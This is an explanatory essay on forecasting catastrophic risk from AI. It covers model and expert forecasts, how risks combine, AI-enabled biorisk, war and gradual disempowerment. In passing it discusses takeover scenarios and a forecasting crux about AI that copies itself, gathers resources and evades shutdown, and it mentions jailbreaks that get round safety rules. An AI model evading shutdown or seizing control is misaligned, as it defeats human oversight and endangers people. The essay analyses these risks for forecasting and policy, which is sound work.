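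In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts of catastrophe from AI systems. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, the project Harford found promising. The Outlook uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model answers separately, and the headline figure is the unweighted median of their answers.

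On 10 September the models forecast the probability of a global catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause. The institute compared their forecasts with those of its human experts, who had answered a similar question in May and June.

| Deadline | Median of four models | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

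For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a mean of 5.25%. The median was 6%, so the middle two answers must both be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was far lower.

The models' medians in the table imply an average annual risk, given no earlier catastrophe, of about 0.14% from late 2027 to 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% after that. The risk for late 2027 to 2030 is about fourteen times the 0.01% for the coming twelve months. Anyone who doubts the 12.3% can at least prompt the models to list the changes behind this early increase, and those changes might be observable by 2028.

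The models also forecast how risk depends on progress. Their median forecast for the best score on the Capabilities Index in March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed that progress would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level to which it assigned a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This raised each model's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The combined increase was a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its human experts about slow and rapid progress, their median for 2050 was 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. The factors of 1.42 and five are hard to compare because the first reflects slightly faster progress over six months and the second reflects a different course for the whole technology.

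The Outlook also covers smaller harms, such as epidemics started by people, cyberattacks and incidents caused by misaligned AI. An event counts toward a given size of harm if its deaths, illness or economic damage reach a threshold, for instance 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. This equates one death with $2.2 million.

### Agreement among models

Four models that roughly agree look more persuasive than they should. OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic the other two, and all four learned from much of the same writing. Suppose that each model's error has the same variance and that the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. The variance of the average of $n$ models, as a share of one model's variance, is

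$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

If the models' errors were independent, averaging four models would cut the variance to a quarter of a single model's. If the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.8, averaging four models cuts the variance only to 85%, and averaging hundreds would still leave about 80%. The tournament's median gained so much accuracy because its participants made different mistakes.

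In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked 241 models the general question that AI Impacts asks researchers. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. The models mentioned surveys, polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks they probably repeat an average of what people have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

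He did find that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Copying alone might not explain this pattern. More capable models might have better reasons for concern, or their training might differ. A model's estimate would be much more informative if developers could keep published estimates out of its training data.

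### Skill on questions that resolve in weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute takes AI models' forecasts seriously mainly because of their record on short-term questions. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports results from the institute's own test. The test includes dataset questions, based on regularly updated figures such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction sites and can concern one-off events. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The institute warns that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

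Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the test had worked largely alone, whereas they normally do better by discussing a question and updating their answers. It added that AI systems might be copying the market prices they could see. In an earlier test, one OpenAI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. Those forecasters include the superforecasters, which undermines their use as a standard for judging AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, adds that nobody has yet tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out luck or *leakage*, in which a model has access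 to information from after the forecast date.

Later evidence has strengthened the case for parity between AI and human forecasters. In early September, two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* in The Straits Times.

Even if the models fully matched superforecasters, that would show only that they can gather and weigh information well on questions that resolve within weeks or months. There is no market price for the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the nearest substitute is the published surveys that Kauk's models mentioned. Superforecasters have no demonstrated skill at that question either, since the 2022 tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. Superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and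 the four models put it at 12.3%. Some of that gap may reflect four years of news, but it suggests that forecasters with similar records can give estimates of long-run risk that differ by a factor of six.

### What an outsider can do

Hanania points to a chart of experts' estimates from 2022, which range from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. More debate is unlikely to narrow this range soon, since four months of debate did not materially change either side's forecasts in the 2022 tournament (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

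An outsider who can't tell which expert is right can still work out which decisions depend on the answer. For estimates spread evenly on that scale, the median is 3.2% and the mean is 14.5%. The table compares three policies. Each is worth adopting only if the risk is above a threshold that depends on the policy's cost and how well it works.

| Threshold | Experts with estimates above it | Decision using the median | Decision using the mean |
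|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | all | adopt | adopt |
| 5% | 43% | reject | adopt |
| 20% | 23% | reject | reject |

The disagreement makes no difference to the policy with the lowest threshold. Rules for reporting accidents or protection for whistleblowers may well be policies like this. An outsider would need a strong reason to side with the most worried quarter of experts before adopting the policy with a 20% threshold. The choice of average matters only for the policy in between. The mean is the better guide to that policy for someone who trusts every expert equally, and it doesn't depend entirely on the most extreme of them. Without the tenth of experts whose estimates are above 50%, the mean falls to 8%, and the policy is still worth adopting.

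One of Hanania's readers thinks that estimates of 2% and 17% call for much the same response, which is true of the cheap policy but not of the one with a 5% threshold. Another points out that some optimists may give low figures because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. Anyone who cites those figures as a reason not to regulate would then be relying on forecasts that assume regulation. An outsider judging a restriction should ask experts to estimate the risk both with and without it.

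Experts and superforecasters should also be asked for predictions that will resolve soon and on which they disagree. One question in the tournament's next batch, which resolves in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the evidence will favour the experts' view of AI's pace by nine to one, and if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters' view by less than 1.1 to one.

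## How AI risk combines with war, pandemics and other risks

Most estimates of AI risk cover disasters that AI causes directly. But AI could also cause disasters indirectly, by provoking a war between countries that fear each other's AI systems or by helping a terrorist grow a virus. It might prevent other disasters. An estimate of how much AI changes humanity's prospects has to include all of these effects without counting any of them twice.

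### Cause, risk factor and protection

AI is the *proximate cause* of a catastrophe when a forecasting question attributes the deaths to AI itself, for example because a misaligned system released a pathogen. AI is a *risk factor* when it makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it, such as when a chatbot teaches a terrorist how to grow a pathogen. AI is a *protection* when it makes a catastrophe less likely, perhaps by helping a laboratory design a vaccine before an outbreak spreads.

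The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of a risk factor to human extinction and collapse in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Specialists had usually sorted such dangers by their main cause, with asteroids in one group and pandemics in another. Ord had worked in global health, where researchers count deaths from cancer and heart attacks but also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. He asks the same question about existential catastrophe. If $X$ is an existential catastrophe this century and $F$ is a risk factor, the contribution of $F$ is

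$$P(X) - P(X \text{ if } F \text{ were eliminated}).$$

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He thinks eliminating it might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. He puts the total at one in six, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, and 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* describes the contribution as over a percentage point. He gives nuclear war only a one in 1,000 chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. On his figures, war adds to existential risk mainly by increasing other risks, for instance by pushing governments to rush to build dangerous weapons or AI systems.

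How much a factor adds to existential risk depends on how likely it is and how much difference it makes. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is 25%, and existential risk is 15% without a war and 21.7% with one. The total risk is then one in six, and eliminating war would remove 1.7 percentage points, as Ord estimates. If war were certain and made the same difference, eliminating it would remove 6.7 points.

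### Adding risks together

If several risks with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

Without independence, $P$ can be as low as the largest single risk, if the smaller disasters happen only when the largest one does. It can be as high as the sum of the risks, capped at 100%, if no two ever happen together. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019), a guide for American dam safety, allows engineers to sum the risks of such *mutually exclusive* events, for example the different branches that leave one point of an event tree.

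Ord published an estimate for each danger over the next hundred years.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
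| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

The rows add up to 19.0%, but the combined risk is 17.8% if the dangers are independent. Ord's total, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice* also reports, is one in six, or 16.7%. These gaps are too small to matter, since Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the first row were 30% instead of 10%, the total under independence would be 36%.

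The choice of rule matters more when one risk is large. Suppose engineered pandemics have a 10% chance of ending humanity's prospects and AI, independently, has a 60% chance. The total risk is 64%, and eliminating the pandemic risk would lower it by only four points, because AI would still cause a catastrophe in most of the cases where a pandemic was prevented. If the AI risk were 10%, eliminating the pandemic risk would lower the total by nine points. Ord notes that the effect is slight when every risk is small.

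Deciding what belongs in each row is harder. *The Precipice* describes an AI system that seizes control, but it also mentions deliberate misuse and "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future". The essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that readers can't tell whether the book's 1 in 10 estimate covers those dangers, or AI that destabilises nuclear strategy. A pathogen terrorists made with AI could belong in the first row or the second. Putting it in both would count it twice, but each author might also leave it out, assuming it belonged in someone else's row.

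### AI's share of the total

Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted in May and June 2026, is one of the few attempts to compare AI with all other dangers together. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause and from AI. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI if AI progresses rapidly.

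Suppose one forecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe of any kind, including AI, at 15%. Let $q$ be her probability of a catastrophe from other causes. If AI catastrophes and other catastrophes never occur together, $q$ is 5%. If an AI catastrophe always comes with another kind, $q$ is 15%. If the two are independent, 85% = 90% × $(1-q)$, so $q$ is about 5.6%.

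The institute also divided each expert's AI risk by the same expert's total risk. The median share was 67% if AI progresses rapidly and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. The first figure happens to equal 10% divided by 15%, but the two calculations can give different results.

Experts who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they found it hard to imagine one without it. The others thought the main dangers outside AI were substantial in their own right. The two sides partly disagree about how to classify catastrophes. One expert could count a nuclear war in which AI gave a false warning as an AI catastrophe, and another could count it as a nuclear catastrophe, even if both gave it the same probability.

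AI's share of the total risk can also be used to roughly estimate the risk from other causes. With slow progress, the median AI risk by 2100 is 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for catastrophes that AI doesn't directly cause. With rapid progress, the same subtraction leaves 5%. Rapid progress therefore adds about eight percentage points to the risk from AI and hardly anything to the rest. Perhaps the experts think AI has little effect on other dangers, or that it raises some and lowers others by similar amounts. They may also have counted any disaster in which AI plays a large part as an AI catastrophe. The calculation combines medians from different people, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

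Shares of this kind don't have to add up to 100%. If the total risk is 15%, with AI involved in 10 percentage points and war in 7, then AI's share is 67% and war's is 47%. At least 2 points must involve both. Epidemiologists face the same overlap when they attribute a single death to both smoking and asbestos. A government that divided its safety budget by these shares would allocate more than 100% of it.

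### What AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

Researchers have measured AI's interaction with engineered disease more carefully than its interaction with any other risk. Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* that AI might increase the number of people able to start a catastrophic pandemic. Very few people want to start one, but as more become able to, the chance grows that one of them wants to. He had earlier told 80,000 Hours that if a hundred times as many people gain the ability, we can learn very little from the historical record about what will happen.

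In a study summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts then reconsidered the question under 13 assumptions about what language models could do. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and several other abilities had effects of a similar size.

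Small annual risks build up. If the risk stayed constant for 25 years, the probability of at least one such epidemic would be

$$1 - 0.997^{25} \approx 7\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.985^{25} \approx 31\%.$$

A survey that classified risks by proximate cause would count all 31 points as epidemic risk and none as AI risk, because a person released a virus and the virus killed people. Ord's measure attributes the extra 24 points to AI, since they would disappear if AI lacked the ability. But the same measure could also attribute most of them to companies that make DNA to order without checking their customers, if checks would have stopped most attackers. The contributions can add up to more than the total because each calculation removes one cause and leaves the others in place. Neither attribution is wrong, but it is more useful for a government to know which cause it can remove most cheaply.

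In another of the study's scenarios, AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median risk is 1.25% a year. It falls to 0.4% if developers keep their best models proprietary and block *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), and if major economies require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Over 25 years, that would cut the probability from 27% to about 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour screening but oppose keeping models closed. The fall to 0.4% assumes both kinds of measure, so it doesn't show whether they are right.

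Most of the experts thought AI would not pass the test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%.

A later experiment suggests that such forecasts should not be taken too literally. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models from the summer of 2025, several with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to complete the three main tasks,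 but only 6.6% and 5.2% did.

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but only about nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It does show that an AI model can score high on a written test well before it can give beginners practical help. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey's definition of such an outbreak was slightly broader than the earlier study's because it included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

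The forecasters hadn't ruled out AI as a risk factor. Their median forecast would be 0.7% a year if a later trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. An annual risk of 0.7% adds up to 16% over 25 years, while 0.2% adds up to 5%. The trial is weak evidence about current models, because developers have released much stronger ones since the summer of 2025.

The 25-year figures are based on a constant annual risk, but the risk will change as AI and defences change. Compounding a single average also overstates the total when the forecaster is unsure of the rate. For example, if the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 3%, the average is 1.5%, which compounds to a 31% chance of an epidemic within 25 years, but the correct figure is 27%.

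A conditional forecast can also fail to separate what an event causes from what it reveals. Ord makes this distinction in discussing climate change. Cutting emissions reduced the danger, whereas better measurements of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide only showed that the danger had been smaller than feared. An expert who learns that AI has matched the virologists may conclude that it has improved at everything else too. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could reflect that conclusion, and removing AI's virology ability would not remove that part.

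An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far smaller than a global catastrophe, which would now mean over 830 million deaths. How much AI adds to the risk of a global catastrophe depends on how quickly epidemics become less likely as their size increases. If the chance that an epidemic exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, about one in 91 of the epidemics in the study would become a global catastrophe, and AI's 24 percentage points would add about a quarter of a point to that risk. If the chance is inversely proportional to the size itself, one in 8,300 would, and AI would add 0.003 of a point.

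### War and cyberattack

No study of nuclear war has asked experts to compare the risk across AI capabilities in this way, but one forecaster's notes show how such an estimate would work. In 2024 seven members of Samotsvety, a group known for accurate forecasting, estimated the chance that each of 16 calamities would kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. One member gave a 40% chance that someone would build superintelligence within the decade, and put the chance of war at 60% if that happened, "due to destabilization", and 25% if it didn't. Together these give a 39% chance of war, so AI indirectly adds 14 points to this person's estimate.

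AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. A government that thought a rival's AI could soon find its submarines might be tempted to strike before that happened. A government might also attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence first.

AI would add to a nuclear risk that Ord thinks has already grown for other reasons since he wrote his book. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to fighting one another, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, also withdrew. Ord had rated the existential risk from nuclear war low partly because scientists know of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction,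 but he now expects the arsenals to grow.

War can also increase the risk from AI. Grey and Segerie call competitive pressure a *risk amplifier*, because it leads developers to deploy systems before testing them properly, which makes every kind of AI risk more likely. War, or the fear of it, is an extreme form of that pressure. If AI makes war more likely and war makes a loss of control over AI more likely, a forecaster who estimates the two separately and assumes they are independent will underestimate the chance that both happen.

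The damage from less severe cyberattacks can be measured in money. The median expert on the Wave 9 panel predicts that Americans will report $46 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. The $24 billion that faster progress adds understates AI's total contribution, because criminals would use AI in the slow case too. Many of the experts expected most of the damage to come from deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages. Those who predicted high losses thought AI would help attackers more than defenders, because old computer systems and human habits are slow to change.

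A cyberattack could kill millions only by disabling things that people need to live, such as power, water or hospitals. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates risks that follow a straight path from cause to harm, such as the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, from those that spread through feedback. In a tightly connected system, such as a highly optimised supply chain, a minor disruption can set off a much larger collapse. One risk could set off another in the same way. If hackers broke into a country's missile-warning system, for example, its generals might take the intrusion for preparation for a nuclear strike.

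### Separate estimates of overlapping dangers

Samotsvety's full list can count the same disaster under several risks, so it doesn't have to assign each disaster to only one. For example, a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

| Calamity | Chance of over a million deaths in one of the next ten years | Range |
|---|---|---|
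| War | 23% | 18–40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15–30% |
| World war | 12% | 5–40% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Accidents with biology or chemistry | 2.4% | 0.8–10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% |

The remaining eight entries are each 1% or less, and include volcanoes and asteroids. (The group's notes on individual items give slightly different figures for war, 25%, and world war, 15%.)

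Adding up the whole list gives about 98%, but this seriously overstates the total because it counts world war and American civil war twice, as both are kinds of war. Leaving them out reduces the sum to 85%. On these figures, the true total is between 23%, the largest entry, and 85%. It would be 61% if the dangers were independent, but several of the forecasters plainly don't think they are.

The forecasts for AI have one of the widest ranges in the table, 1% to 40%, partly because the forecasters disagreed over what to include. One multiplied a 40% chance of superintelligence by a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, added 12 percentage points for worlds without it, and reached 40%, a total that includes wars fought with AI. Another was unsure whether wars that AI causes should count. The seven forecasters might agree more about what will happen than the range implies.

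Samotsvety's list places AI behind war and natural pandemics, whereas Wave 9's experts attribute two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid. The forecasts cover different periods and come from different people, but the size of the disasters they consider may explain much of the difference. Four pandemics in the past century killed more than a million people in a year, which implies a 34% chance of another within ten years before any adjustment for better medicine. No war or pandemic in that century killed a tenth of humanity in five years. Raising the threshold from a million deaths to 830 million therefore excludes most of the familiar dangers, and AI makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

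### How much AI could protect us

People who favour faster progress often answer that AI will also reduce other dangers. How much it can reduce them depends on how large they are without AI. Ord told 80,000 Hours that natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, must be small because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If they had a 1% chance of ending humanity in each century, the probability of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. He concludes that the true risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century, so even perfect protection against natural dangers would reduce the risk of extinction by less than 0.05 percentage points per century.

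Any large benefit has to come from preventing disasters that people cause or help to spread. Ord does not count pandemics as purely natural, because travel and trade spread disease more easily than in the past. Defences against pandemics could improve. Ord notes that experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. He is hopeful about machines that read all the genetic material in a sample, which could detect an unknown virus in waste water before anyone noticed symptoms. When he wrote *The Precipice*, biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and AI has since predicted the structures of 200 million. But he warns that faster progress in biology may create new risks before people can prepare for them.

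Protection has to be set against the danger that AI adds. Let $a$ be the risk from AI itself, $b$ the risk from everything else without AI, and $s$ the fraction of $b$ that AI removes. If the risks are independent, AI lowers the total only when

$$a < \frac{sb}{1 - b(1-s)}.$$

If the other risks come to 6% and AI halves them, AI lowers the total only if its own risk is below 3.1%. Wave 9's estimate for slow progress, 2%, is below that limit, and its estimate for rapid progress, 10%, is far above it. The 6% and the halving are invented, but even if AI eliminated the other risks entirely, its own risk would have to be below that 6% to lower the total. This comparison counts only catastrophes. Someone who also values cures and prosperity could accept a higher total risk, and Growiec and Prettner modelled this tradeoff.

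### When the harm accumulates

These calculations treat a catastrophe as an event with a date. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that this leaves out a second kind of danger. A *decisive* risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. A society can survive each one alone, but together they weaken it until a shock it could once have withstood causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

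Grey and Segerie also separate decisive from accumulative risks. Their accumulative risks are the decay of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, the freezing of present-day values and growing dependence on machines. None of these requires an AI system to misbehave. One harm can also lead to another. In Chin's example, automation causes mass unemployment, which leads to political unrest that breaks down society.

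A tail risk can become the most likely outcome as it accumulates over time. Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable collapse is 0.2% this year, and that the gradual weakening of institutions raises that chance by a tenth of its value each year. The total risk is about 3% over the first decade and 18% over 25 years, compared with 5% over 25 years if the annual risk had stayed constant. Collapse is very unlikely in any one of those 25 years, and a forecaster would still call it a tail risk. But the total passes 50% in the 38th year, so collapse becomes more likely than not without anyone having seen a turning point.

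In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slow route to disaster that requires no collapse. They argue that governments, markets and culture serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, that dependence fades, and with it much of the pressure on institutions to look after human interests. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in the others. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to regulate them. People could permanently lose influence without a war, a plague or an AI rebellion. In this scenario the disaster is not a tail event, because each step toward it is ordinary and expected.

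One objection is that people would notice they were losing control. If AI systems do what their users want, users could ask them whether this is happening and how to prevent it, and would get better advice than anyone has had before. Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to make that advice hard to follow, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and the same goes for countries. This argument is plausible for any single company but weaker for governments, which often restrain competition, for example by limiting working hours.

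Another objection is that people could lose their jobs but keep their power, because they would still own shares and have votes. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test, since their governments also depend little on their citizens' work. Many are autocracies. Norway is a democracy, but it was already a stable one before it found oil, and its citizens used their votes to claim the revenue. This suggests that people who secure their rights before they lose economic importance may keep them, but it doesn't show that those rights would last against systems far more capable than the people who hold them.

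Humanity has a mixed record of responding to past dangers. Ord reports that carbon emissions are no longer on the worst path scientists had considered, partly because people acted to reduce them. The response to COVID-19 was less encouraging. Countries united against the threat for a few months before old divisions returned, and Ord found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. The pandemic was also sudden and visible, with daily death counts, whereas a gradual loss of human influence to AI would have no such count to alert people.

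There is no obvious date on which a forecast of gradual disempowerment could be judged right or wrong, but forecasters can track some of the predicted changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9, the median expert thought the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies would stay at about two until 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, the same experts saw a one-in-four chance that at least two of the eight democracies on that list would have become authoritarian by then.

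## Why forecasters disagree on whether the likely path is survivable

Forecasters who disagree about AI can name in advance the events that would change their minds, then see which ones happen. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to do this. In April and May 2023, the researchers paid 22 people with very different estimates of the danger to spend eight weeks working out together why they disagreed.

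### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI this century below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The sceptics began by reading the case for worrying about AI. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both tried to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

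The forecasters predicted whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than most writers do, as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
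| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks of argument, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The organisers had recruited people who disagreed, so the gap does not show how divided opinion is in general, but the discussion barely narrowed it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. One participant moved from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

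Some readers of the 2022 tournament suspected that superforecasters gave low figures because they had not properly understood the arguments. In a survey at the end of this project, both groups could summarise the other side's best arguments well. However, the sceptics' summary left out the argument that humanity survives only if many things go right, which is also Soares's starting point. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The missing argument may not have come up much, since Rosenberg and his co-authors quote only one concerned participant making it.

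### Events that might change their minds

Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Without any of these events, the median estimates of this risk were about 0.1% for sceptics and 25% for concerned participants.

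| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: sceptics | Chance it happens: concerned | Catastrophe risk if it does: sceptics | Catastrophe risk if it does: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI kills large numbers of people twice, and more the second time | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| The computing power needed to match the best AI result in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | 0.3% | 32% |
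| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| An enforced international agreement stops AI research for at least six months | 3% | 5% | 0.09% | 9% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

The question in the top row was the best one for bringing the groups together. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would have narrowed their disagreement most by learning the answer to some version of it. But the expected effect was small. In the pair the researchers used as typical, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the participants' estimates would move to 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30 points. If evaluators did not, it would shrink to about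 19. The researchers combined the pair's estimates into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. Learning the answer would therefore remove about one point, or 5%, of the disagreement on average.

Even this small reduction depends on the sceptic being right about how likely the evaluators are to report a positive finding. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold once she knows the answer. The average gap falls by almost two points if the chance of a positive finding is 15%, as the sceptic thought, but stays at 22.7 points if the chance is 31.5%, as the concerned participant thought.

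The same rule limits how much any sceptic can expect to change her mind. If her probability is now $p$, the chance that she will ever hold a probability of $q$ or more is at most $p/q$. Someone at 0.12% can therefore expect at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. A concerned participant at 20% can consistently expect up to an 80% chance of becoming as relaxed as the sceptics, because she already thinks catastrophe will probably not happen. A question was therefore likely to greatly reduce the disagreement only if it had a probable answer that would greatly reassure concerned participants. They thought the most reassuring answers were improbable, and gave an accepted solution to alignment, for example, a 5% chance.

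Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither 4% annual growth in the American economy nor a United States law requiring developers to test AI systems before deployment would have changed the median estimate in either group. The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned participants trusted alignment researchers.

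### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. Participants estimated the chance that, within 1,000 years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or reduce people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant said 40%.

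Concerned participants placed most of this risk before 2100, while sceptics spread theirs more evenly. At a constant annual rate, a 30% risk over a thousand years comes to about 2.7% by 2100. Someone with that view would expect people to survive this century but still think the long-run danger very serious, and one sceptic wrote that a 1% risk is high.

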